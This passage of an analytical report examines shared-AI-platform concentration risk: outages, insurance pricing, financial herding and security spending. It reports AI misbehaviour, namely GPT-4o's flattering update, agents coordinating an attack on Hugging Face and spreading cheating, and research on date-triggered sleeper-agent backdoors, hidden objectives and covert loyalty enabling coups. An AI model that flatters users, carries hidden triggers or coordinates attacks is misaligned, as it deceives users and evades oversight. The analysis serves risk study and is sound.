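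The message board mattered because it made a method that one agent discovered available to hundreds, much as the shared record spread cheating in Vaid's experiments. The choice of target also matters, because an intruder who altered the few models that account for much of Hugging Face's downloads could pass a flaw to a very large number of users. METR's account suggests that these agents had a different aim, but another intruder might attempt it.

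### Changes that nobody announced

In April 2025, ChatGPT kept working but gave unreliable advice, unlike most of the earlier failures, which stopped a service or let an intruder in. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April, and users soon noticed that the model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

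OpenAI said in two published explanations that the update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the part of training that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

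On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted only days because users complained loudly and the old version was still available. A less obvious change, such as slightly worse advice on drug doses, might have produced few complaints.

Anthropic took longer to find the three overlapping bugs that, according to its post-mortem, lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese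 characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made a model choose unlikely words.

Anthropic's own tests didn't reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users encountered the bugs. User reports were confusing because the three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic fixed the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and needed about two more weeks to apply the fix everywhere.

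The model's weights were the same throughout, but the effect on customers depended heavily on which supplier they used to reach Claude. At its peak, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Running one model on two clouds can protect against mistakes in how a provider runs the model, but it can't correct mistakes that come from the weights. It would also have given customers a simple way to detect the fault. Two copies of the same model should perform about equally well on the same questions, so a persistent gap means something is wrong with one of the services.

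### Losing a model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. People who had built working habits around GPT-4o, or had become attached to its manner, suddenly had a different model, even though nothing had broken. After many complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days for paying users, but not for free users.

Businesses that used GPT-4o in their own software could keep using it, which greatly limited the damage. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but for a service as large as ChatGPT, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

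After OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o, no other company could offer it, because its weights were closed. A second supplier could have offered a model that did the same job, which is enough for someone summarising meetings. But a hospital that has spent months testing one model's answers would have to start its tests again. With an open-weight model, the hospital could have kept its own copy.

Willison quotes a developer who had chosen Grok 4.1 Fast for a project, seems to have lost access to it, and told its maker "I will never depend on one of your products again". Willison also quotes Elon Musk, who owns the company, reserving the right to take back the computing power that Anthropic rents in Memphis. Doing so could disrupt Claude for customers who have no contract with Musk's company and may not know they depend on it.

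Some organisations stop using a shared system before they lose access to it. Lotz recounts that the International Criminal Court decided to stop using Microsoft's software after the US government imposed sanctions on the court, because it feared that its work might otherwise come to a halt. The decision shows how seriously the court took the risk, but it isn't evidence that the court would have been cut off.

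### When a second supplier would have helped

Whether a second supplier would have helped depends mainly on whether it differed from the first at the layer that failed:

| Case | What users shared | Would a second supplier have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software | Yes, on machines that ran a different product |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | A model update | Yes, if the customer noticed the change |
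| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | A hosted model | Yes, if a different model would do |
| Claude's worse answers, August 2025 | The systems that ran the model | Yes, even one offering the same model |
| Amazon, October 2025 | One cloud region | Yes, if it didn't depend on that region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A network in front of websites | Only one that didn't use Cloudflare |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A gateway library | No, if both were behind the gateway |
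| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A site for sharing models | Only for files with a separate, trusted copy |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | An infrastructure provider | Yes, if it used a different provider |
| Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, September 2026 | Probably a computing centre, for Claude and Grok | Partly, depending on the pair |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Email gateways | Yes, if staff could switch without Microsoft's tools |

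Two suppliers clearly failed together from one cause in the Cloudflare case, and probably did so in the case of Claude and Grok. The LiteLLM attack could expose a customer's accounts with several suppliers at once, even though the suppliers' own services kept running. In each case, different brands shared something beneath or between them. A buyer who chose a second AI company only because it competed with the first would have missed all three risks.

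In most of the other rows, customers could switch, but only if they had already prepared. CrowdStrike's customers couldn't install a rival product on machines that wouldn't start. During the Microsoft outage, a spare email account was of little use to someone whose contacts and documents were in Outlook and OneDrive. In the two cases where answers got worse, customers would also have had to notice a problem before switching.

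There were also sometimes cheaper protections than a second supplier. Falling back to Sonnet would have helped on 3 September, an earlier version of LiteLLM was safe, and paper procedures kept some courts working. CrowdStrike, OpenAI and Cloudflare could have reduced the harm by releasing their changes to a small group first and watching for problems, although OpenAI's small trial shows that this works only if the provider measures the right thing.

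### Failures that produce no report

These cases overrepresent failures that are easy to notice, because a failure has to attract attention before anyone writes about it. People notice an outage within minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, whereas Anthropic's first bug lasted a month, even though many programmers were using Claude every day. Where users can't easily judge an answer, as with a medical risk score, a similar bug could last far longer or never be discovered.

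Differences in detection can distort how common each kind of failure appears in published reports. Suppose shared AI platforms have 50 outages and 50 silent faults in a year, and 90% of the outages but 10% of the silent faults lead to a published report. The record would contain 45 outages and five silent faults. Someone who read every report would conclude that outages were nine times as common as silent faults, even though the two were equally common.

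Successful backups also rarely make the news, because journalists have little to report when one provider fails and its customers switch smoothly to another. Suppose that 95 out of 100 outages affect one provider and five affect two at once. If the press covers all five double failures but only five of the single ones, half of the reported outages will involve two providers, although the true proportion is 5%. The events of 3 September show that rival services can fail together, but not how often this happens.

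A cluster of reports can mislead in the same way. Walker found that Downdetector received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but the 30 days that included that week had three major outages, fewer than the typical five. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker that "No one notices when things go right" and that the incidents had very little in common.

Published reports also differ in how much they explain. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare described their faults in enough detail for outsiders to follow each step, while SpaceXAI apologised for the Memphis outage without disclosing its cause. Faults in a company's own software are probably better documented than faults in something it rents, because the company may not know, or may not be free to disclose, what happened at its supplier. Customers could fill part of this gap by recording each time they switched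 to a backup and whether it worked, including switches nobody else noticed.

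## Loss scenarios from insurers, financial supervisors and AI safety researchers

No failure of a shared AI platform has yet been a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the worst case from past losses. Insurers, financial supervisors and AI safety researchers instead describe hypothetical events and work out their effects. These scenarios can show how large a loss could be and what would have to go wrong first, but they rarely show how likely the loss is.

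### Why one upstream fault is hard to price

Insurance is affordable because most policyholders don't claim in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure:

| Claims on 10,000 policies | Independent failures | 10% of failures have a shared cause | All failures have one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per year | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
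| Level reached once in 250 years | $127 million | $117 million | $10 billion |
| Chance that every company claims in a given year | Almost zero | 0.1% | 1% |

Suppose the insurer must hold enough capital to pay the once-in-250-years claims, and its investors want an 8% return on that capital. It would have to charge each company about $10,200 a year if failures were independent and $89,200 if they all had one cause, although the average loss is the same. The middle column is more dangerous for the insurer because it would charge only about $10,100 and go bankrupt about once in 1,000 years. The shared failure is too rare to affect the once-in-250-years claims that determine how much capital it holds.

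In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that reliance on a few foundation models is the clearest new problem for insurers, because a fault in one model can cause losses for many policyholders at once. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". The comparison is based on what insurers say publicly, so it doesn't predict which claims an insurer would pay.

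Insurers also struggle to tell how much of this risk they already carry. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that don't mention AI, such as those for cyber attacks or professional mistakes. An insurer that hasn't asked its customers which models they use can't tell whether its portfolio resembles the first column of the table or the last.

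Insurers may add to the problem by reusing the same models themselves. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, warns that this makes them depend on shared predictions. If ten insurers rely on one model and it underestimates a risk, all ten will charge too little to cover it.

### Exclusions and low limits

Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued forms that took effect in January 2026 and let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies cover harm to other people. Trout and colleagues report that several large insurers filed exclusions of their own and that US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. Cyber insurers seem less inclined to withdraw. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto,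 2026) cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI.

A blanket exclusion removes more cover than the shared risk requires. If a company's chatbot invents a refund policy, the resulting claim has no bearing on other policyholders, and an insurer can price it like any other mistake. Trout and colleagues therefore prefer a narrower exclusion, for losses that arise from a failure at the company that supplies the model. This exclusion is hard to apply. If an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, the cause might be the model or the way the customer set it up, and without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell which.

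Insurers also limit how much each policy pays, with specialist AI policies paying up to $50 million. The limit protects an insurer from a very large claim by one customer, but not from claims by many customers at once. An insurer that sells 200 such policies to companies using the same model could owe $10 billion if they all claim the full amount.

Insurers and policyholders can even disagree about how many events occurred. Suppose a faulty model causes a company to overcharge 1,000 customers by $50,000 each, and the company must pay the first $100,000 of any loss itself. The insurer pays nothing if each customer counts as a separate loss, but owes $49.9 million ($50 million less one deduction) if the fault counts as one event. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the World Trade Center's two towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies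 specify whether errors traceable to one bad dataset count as a single loss.

None of these measures makes the underlying failure less likely or less harmful. An exclusion moves the loss from an insurer to its customers, who are even less able to spread it.

### Modelled losses

The best-developed scenarios concern cloud outages. In *Cloud Down* (2018), the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that if one of the top three cloud providers went offline in the United States for three to six days, businesses would lose $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Companies now depend on clouds much more, so the same outage would probably cost more.

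Real outages have cost insurers less, partly because they have been shorter. The modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses from Amazon's October 2025 outage at between $38 million and $581 million. Cyber policies often pay for lost business only after a waiting period of eight hours or more, so an outage that ends the same day causes few large claims. An outage of several days would outlast almost every waiting period, and insured losses would rise much faster than the length of the outage.

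Trout and colleagues believe private insurers could cope with a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. By that standard, the 2018 cloud scenario would be painful but manageable. They also describe an AI disaster that causes about $100 billion of direct damage and then costs the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. Most of that loss would come from people's reactions, as insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI and investors sold their shares. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments stepped in. But Trout and colleagues give no probability for their scenario, and the ratio of economic loss to direct damage, which they put at 20 or more, depends on how long the panic lasts.

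No comparable model seems to exist for the failure of an AI provider. Trout and colleagues found that none of the safety programmes they reviewed was modelling correlated failures across AI agents. They urged modelling firms to start, using scenarios that define the event, trace how losses would spread, and estimate the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. In the middle column of the table above, the 250-year figure would not include the shared failure, so insurers should also estimate what they would owe if it happened, however unlikely they think it is.

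They are optimistic that insurers can learn to price such risks, because nuclear insurers were rating incidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data. Those insurers relied on engineers who inspected each site. But AI models change every few months, so an inspection goes out of date much sooner. Trout and two co-authors work for a company that develops standards for insuring AI, so they have a commercial interest in the market's growth.

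### The Zurich and St. Gallen report

In late November 2026, the insurer Zurich and researchers at the University of St. Gallen released a report, *The AI resilience challenge*, that distinguishes two ways losses can spread. Concentration means that many companies rely on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems fail in the same way because they have similar data, assumptions or design, even if no provider has an outage.

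According to Cueto, the report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The first covers limited losses that existing insurance can handle in principle. The second covers faults with a clear cause that can affect many companies at once, which would include most of the outages of 2025 and 2026. The third covers errors that are hard to understand, where it may be unclear who is liable. The fourth covers systemic risks whose scale and causes nobody can determine in advance. A risk can change zones, so a fault in a hospital model might move from the first zone to the second as more hospitals adopt the model.

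The report suggests watching the insurance market for signs that risks are becoming unmanageable, such as higher premiums, lower coverage limits and more exclusions. These signs are ambiguous, because premiums also rise when insurers lose money on something else. Claims could be more informative, because an insurer that covers many companies might notice that several have received similar complaints about different AI products, a pattern none of those companies could see alone.

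For Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), researchers interviewed 50 experts, but 36 of them were Zurich executives, so the report mainly shows how one large insurer views the problem. The report notes that it doesn't measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. It recommends that companies map their dependence beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can keep working without AI. For the largest losses, it suggests schemes shared between insurers and governments, like those that exist for terrorism and natural disasters.

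### Financial firms that act alike

Financial supervisors worry about outages too, but also that many firms using similar models trained on similar data may all decide to sell the same assets at the same time, even if no system fails. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed this among the main risks of AI in a 2024 report. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned the same year that reliance on the same algorithms could worsen herding and fire sales, in which forced selling drives down prices and so forces more selling.

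Suppose 100 funds each hold $1 billion of the same bonds, and bad news gives each fund's model a 20% chance of selling a tenth of its bonds. Suppose also that the market can absorb $3 billion of sales without a sharp fall in price. If the models decide independently, about 20 funds sell, for a total of about $2 billion, and sales exceed $3 billion only 0.6% of the time. If all the funds use one model, there is an 80% chance that none of them sell and a 20% chance that they all do, for a total of $10 billion. Average sales are still $2 billion, but the total now exceeds $3 billion 20% of the time.

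In a 2025 paper on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England also described a slower scenario. If many banks use models with the same weakness, they may underestimate the risk of a certain kind of loan and lend too much for years. The Bank compared this to the collective misjudgement of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. This overlending might be harder to stop than a sudden sale, because a bank that compared its lending with its rivals' would find nothing unusual.

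Both dangers exist without AI. In September 2022, British pension funds with similar strategies all had to sell government bonds at the same time, and the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds to stop the collapse in prices. AI adds to these dangers if it makes firms more alike than they already were. In the experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models copied one another less than human professionals did, but each model received different private information. Two instances of a model that receive the same news may make the same trade without copying anyone.

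*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which programs that learn by trial and error trade alongside other kinds of trader. When prices were noisy, the programs permanently avoided aggressive trades after a few unlucky losses. Because they learned in similar ways, they all became too cautious, so they competed less and made higher profits than they would have under normal competition, without communicating. This made the market less efficient but didn't cause a crash, and the programs were much simpler than today's language models.

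Supervisors have a suitable design for a stress test. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to ten days of severe market stress. It worked out the combined effect of their answers, then asked them again. Some funds had planned to borrow from banks that didn't intend to lend to them, which no firm could have discovered by testing only itself. The exercise was not about AI, but in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests, and Trout and colleagues supported the call in July.

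An AI version would have to test the models themselves, because staff may not be able to predict what their models would do. A supervisor could give every firm's system the same market data, collect the proposed trades, calculate the resulting prices and repeat. If the trades were much more alike than those of human traders given the same data, that would be good evidence for the supervisors' concern. The test would still depend on the supervisor choosing a kind of stress that exposes what the models have in common.

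### A hidden flaw in many critical roles

AI safety researchers consider a worse case, in which one widely used model has a hidden flaw, harmful goals or a secret loyalty to someone that affects its behavior in many critical roles at once. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes automated systems that fail together after society has become too dependent on them to recover. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers models that secretly serve one person, who might use them to seize power if the models also controlled military systems.

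Even if such a model exists, the argument needs five more steps. Many important organisations must deploy it, something must set off all the copies at about the same time, they must act before anyone detects the problem, there must be no working fallback, and the harm must be irreversible. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is 33%. At 50% each it is 3%, and at 20% it is 0.03%. Moderate disagreement about each step therefore leads to very different estimates of the overall probability.

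Wide deployment is the easiest step of the argument to accept. Trout and colleagues say three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, but this figure doesn't distinguish a model that summarises meetings from one that controls a power station. The argument depends on copies of one model, or of closely related models, having real authority in many places, and nobody publishes a count of such copies.

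A single trigger could make many copies of a model misbehave at once. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Copies with such a flaw could all respond to the same date without communicating. Price and colleagues (2024) also trained models to misbehave when they saw headlines from after their training ended, though safety training removed that flaw more easily than one triggered by a fixed phrase.

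In these experiments, researchers planted the trigger. A model that had developed harmful goals on its own would have no agreed signal to act, and its copies would see different information in different jobs. They might communicate, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face, but about 500 of those 1,200 agents didn't join in. If copies act at different times, the first ones give everyone else a warning.

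Whether people find the flaw first depends a great deal on their access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model questions, as most customers do.

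Wide use also makes a flaw harder to hide. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day and accidentally reveals a flaw in one of every million answers. That is 1,000 slips a day, so even if people recognise and report only one in 10,000 of them, the first report would come after about ten days on average. A flaw that never shows before it is triggered would escape this kind of detection, and after that there may be too little time to prevent the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly, but millions of computers had already crashed.

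The last two steps are currently weaker. Most organisations that use AI still have people who remember how to work without it, and the failures of recent years were largely reversible. Airlines resumed flights and Microsoft restored its email. But staff leave and skills fade, so a fallback that works today may not work in five years. Irreversible harm requires a model that can release a weapon, shut off power to patients or transfer command of armed forces without a person's approval. Organisations can refuse to grant models those powers, and Nagaraj and Lee's theorems support this kind of prevention over later review.

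### Replies to the catastrophic argument

Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways. This variety helped in September 2026, when Claude's Sonnet model kept working while Opus returned errors. It offers less protection against a hidden flaw, because one company's models often share training data and methods, and an employee who corrupted the training process might corrupt all of them.

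They also say most application developers keep a backup with another provider ready to take over. Ramp's finding that only 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic casts doubt on this, although software developers may be better prepared than other businesses. More importantly, a backup takes over only when the main model visibly fails. A model with a secret loyalty would keep answering normally, so nothing would trigger the switch.

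Differences between applications would probably prevent many failures. A bank and a hospital give the same model different instructions, tools and permissions, so a flaw may be harmful in one and harmless in the other. But a flaw can be serious without causing harm everywhere. If 10,000 organisations each deploy the model and the flaw is harmful in only 5% of those deployments, 500 organisations have a problem at the same time. A trigger such as a date would also reach every application, whatever its purpose.

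Humans can take over from a failed AI system if there are enough of them. Suppose the system does 90% of a department's work and the remaining staff do 10%. If the staff double their output during a failure, they can do 20% of the work, and the rest must wait. They also have to decide to switch the system off, which is difficult when the evidence is unclear and switching it off would stop most of the work. An organisation can keep its staff able to take over by regularly running the process without AI, but it has to pay for staff it doesn't normally need.

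A provider can correct a hosted model for everyone at once. Trout and colleagues add that developers replace much of the technology every few months, so a hidden defect has less time to do damage than asbestos did. They note that attacks that could affect all AI agents have so far appeared only in research demonstrations, and that none has caused a major loss. But someone must first notice and understand the flaw, and a correction can't reverse harm already done or reach copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. Corrections are least useful against a secret loyalty planted by the provider's own staff, because those staff may be the people who issue them.

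## How much safety and security investment a shared platform needs

In the hundred-hospital example, harm jumped tenfold once ten hospitals were down, so the shared platform had to be ten times as reliable as the separate ones. Harm may grow more smoothly than that, and how fast it grows determines how much reliability a provider has to pay for.

### The break-even rule

Let D(k) be the total loss when k firms' platforms fail in the same year. A shared platform with N users costs D(N) whenever it fails. If sharing also saves the users S a year in running costs, it breaks even when its yearly chance of failure is:

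q = (average of D(k) with separate platforms + S) / D(N)

Suppose 100 firms each have their own platform, each platform has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the loss when k platforms fail in the same year is k to the power 1.5. The loss is then 1 for one failure, 8 for four, and 1,000 for all 100. If the platforms fail independently, the average loss is 3.36 a year. Ignoring any savings from sharing, a single platform used by all 100 firms would keep the average loss below that only if its chance of failing were less than 0.34% a year, or about once in 300 years, which is about a sixth of the rate for each separate platform.

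The answer is very sensitive to the way losses grow:

| Loss from k failures | Average loss, separate platforms | Loss if all 100 fail | Break-even failure rate | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 2.00 | 100 | 2.0% | None |
| k^1.25 | 2.57 | 316 | 0.81% | 2.5 times |
| k^1.5 | 3.36 | 1,000 | 0.34% | 6 times |
| k² | 5.96 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 34 times |

If loss is linear, as in the first row, a shared platform only needs to be as reliable as the separate ones. The number of firms matters much less than the exponent. With 1,000 firms and an exponent of 1.5, the platform must be 6.9 times as reliable, and at that exponent the figure never exceeds 7.1, however many firms join. Nobody seems to have measured the exponent for AI failures, and it surely differs between drafting letters and running an emergency department.

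The more money sharing saves, the more often the shared platform can be allowed to fail. If a single failure costs $1 million and sharing saves each firm $10,000 a year, the permitted failure rate rises from 0.34% to 0.44%. If each firm saves $50,000, the rate rises to 0.84%, and at about $166,000 the shared platform can fail as often as the separate ones did.

The comparison also favors the separate platforms by assuming that they fail independently. If 10% of their failures have a shared cause that hits all 100 firms, such as an outage in a common cloud, their average loss is 4.9 and the shared platform breaks even at 0.49%.

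However, the rule depends only on average losses, so a loss of about 3.36 every year counts the same as a loss of 1,000 every 300 years. An insurer or government that couldn't absorb the larger loss should set a stricter target.

### What a provider would choose to spend

Gordon and Loeb published the standard model of security spending in 2002. A firm has a probability v of a breach that would cost it L, so its expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. The firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains that, for two broad classes of security technology, the best amount never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss.

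A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose every extra dollar cuts the remaining probability of a loss by the same proportion, and let x be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar prevents. The best amount to spend is a fraction (ln x)/x of the total expected loss. This fraction is zero if the first dollar prevents only $1 of loss, and 23% if it prevents $10. It falls to 5% if the first dollar prevents $100, because a small budget then removes nearly all the risk. The maximum is 1/e, or about 37%, when the first dollar prevents $2.72.

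The University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2026) presents 37% as a practical benchmark for company budgets. A shared platform can meet it and still be badly underprotected, because the benchmark is based only on the provider's own potential losses.

To see this, take the 100 firms again, with a total loss of $1 billion if their shared platform fails. The platform starts with a 2% chance of failure, and each $250,000 a year halves that chance. Suppose the provider would bear $50 million of the loss and its customers the rest:

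| | Provider counts only its own loss | Provider counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $0.37 million | $1.45 million |
| Spending as a share of the expected loss counted | 37% | 7% |
| Remaining chance of failure | 0.72% | 0.04% |
| Total expected loss plus spending | $7.6 million | $1.8 million |

The separate platforms had an expected loss of $3.4 million, so sharing is clearly better in the second column and clearly worse in the first. The provider in the first column acted rationally and spent the largest share that the 37% rule allows. For sharing to break even there, the provider would have to bear about $138 million of the loss, or 14%, through refunds, lawsuits or lost customers.

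Gordon and Loeb later extended their model to include harm to others. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, reached the same conclusion about cyberattacks in general in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), which says that private firms may rationally underinvest in security because attacks also harm others.

The model also takes the starting probability as given, but a platform will draw more attacks once it passes the attacker threshold, the number of users at which it becomes the better target. The 37% limit can also fail when security has to be bought in large units. If an isolated data centre gives no protection until it is finished, and then removes nearly all the risk, a firm could sensibly spend 90% of its expected loss on building it.

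### Customers who endanger one another

Customers can also protect themselves, but whether they do may depend on what other customers do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) gives the example of an airline that screens its own bags but can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The paper finds that, for a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms have two stable outcomes, one where they all invest in protection and one where none do.

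For example, suppose 50 firms share one gateway. Each has a 10% chance of a breach through its own carelessness, which would cost it $1 million. Protection against such a breach costs $60,000. Each unprotected firm has a 5% chance of infecting any given other firm, even if that firm has protection. If the other 49 firms have all bought protection, buying it prevents an expected loss of $100,000 and is worthwhile. If none of them has, a firm that buys protection will probably be infected anyway. Because a firm can lose the $1 million only once, protection is then worth only $8,100, and no firm buys it.

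A regulator or platform owner could move this group from one outcome to the other by getting 40 of the firms to adopt protection. Protection would then be worth $63,000 to each of the remaining ten, and they would buy it without being required to. The owner could instead isolate customers from one another. If isolation cuts the chance of infection from 5% to 0.5%, protection is worth at least $78,000 to each firm, whatever the others do. Isolation therefore limits the spread of a breach and also gives each customer a reason to buy protection.

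Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, compared weak protection, which stops only direct attacks, with strong protection, which also stops infection from neighbours. Strong protection is most valuable to a firm when its neighbours are unprotected, so as more firms buy it, the rest have less reason to. Improving a security product can therefore reduce the number of firms that use it. With either kind of protection, the firms' own choices leave the network less secure than would be best for them as a group.

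### Why an upstream provider may underinvest

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Bad advice hurts the agencies, so they will pay more for a safer model. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over its fee. Each agency can also do its own safety training, which helps only that agency.

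The provider's training helps every agency at once, so its return grows with the number of customers, and with enough customers the provider may do all the safety work. But bargaining gives the provider only part of the benefit. Suppose it captures half, customers pay a flat subscription, and the usefulness of its training data grows with the square root of the amount. If the agencies also do their own training, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit.

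In that case the agencies make up the shortfall, and the finished chatbots are just as safe but cost more to make safe. If the agencies do no training, any shortfall remains. Competition instead leads agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits, because each wants a safer chatbot than its rivals. A minimum standard never reduces safety investment in this model, but a very strict one can make the provider leave the market.

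Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that decline predictably with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Its main analysis also assumes that the provider isn't liable for accidents. The incentive problem is probably worse for the failures that matter most on a shared platform. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't fix its supplier's data centre or guard its supplier's model weights. It is also unlikely to pay a higher fee for protection against an event that neither it nor the supplier has ever seen.

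### Making each failure smaller

Investment in safety and security can reduce either the chance of a failure or the number of users it reaches. Staged release limits the number of users affected by sending an update to a few customers before the rest.

The first group has to be the right size. Suppose a faulty update would cost k^1.5 if it reached k of the 100 firms, and each firm in the trial has a 30% chance of revealing the fault before the full release:

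| Firms in the trial | Chance of missing the fault | Average loss from a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 700 |
| 5 | 17% | 177 |
| 12 | 1.4% | 55 |
| 30 | Almost zero | 164 |
| No trial | | 1,000 |

A trial with one firm usually misses the fault, while a trial with 30 finds it but causes a lot of damage first. These figures hold only if the trial measures the right thing, which OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update didn't. Staging also has to cover data files and settings, because the precautions CrowdStrike's customers took covered only programs. Staging delays urgent security fixes for the customers who get updates last, so a provider may need a faster schedule for those fixes.

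Rollback returns everyone to the previous version, which limits the damage from faults that reach users. It requires the provider to keep the old version ready to run, with enough computing power to serve everyone and data in a format the old version can still read. OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o took about a day, even though the old model was available.

A provider can also divide its customers into cells, each with its own servers, database and network connections. If 100 firms are split evenly among ten cells that each fail independently 2% of the time, the average loss is 6.8, compared with 20 for an undivided platform with the same failure rate. Dividing the platform raises the break-even failure rate from 0.34% to about 1%, so each cell needs to be only twice as reliable as the old separate platforms, instead of six times as reliable.

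Cells cost more to run, because each needs its own spare capacity. They also do little about flaws in the model, since every cell runs the same weights. A provider can get some protection by updating the cells on different days, as in a staged release.

### Protecting the model weights

RAND (2024), a research organisation, set out five security levels for protecting model weights from theft, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The first two deal with amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The upper three, known as SL3 to SL5, require several independent layers of defence:

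| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

As with backups, a shared cause of failure limits how much extra security layers help. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, eight independent layers would let through one attack in 100 million. But if 1% of the breaches at each layer come from a cause common to all the layers, such as one stolen administrator account, at least one attack in 1,000 gets through.

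SL3 mostly means reducing the ways an attacker could get to the weights. Few people can access them, and only through software that prevents copying. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, and SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible. Its experts disagreed deeply about the top levels. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 was enough against any attacker to thinking no system could slow the most capable states.

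In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) focuses on what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. Few companies will pay for all this alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of security costs much more than the last while the benefits go to society as a whole, which is the problem in the two-column example above. It also says that some of what SL5 needs, such as counterintelligence, can come only from governments. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found similar obstacles to protecting the techniques used to build models, which are harder to guard than weights because researchers carry them in their heads.

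A platform's users, though, need more than protection against theft. If someone copies a model's weights, the original keeps running, but the thief can search the copy in private for inputs that make it fail and use them against every customer. RAND's levels aren't designed to protect a model's integrity or availability, although some of their measures, such as limiting access and checking systems for changes, would also make tampering harder.

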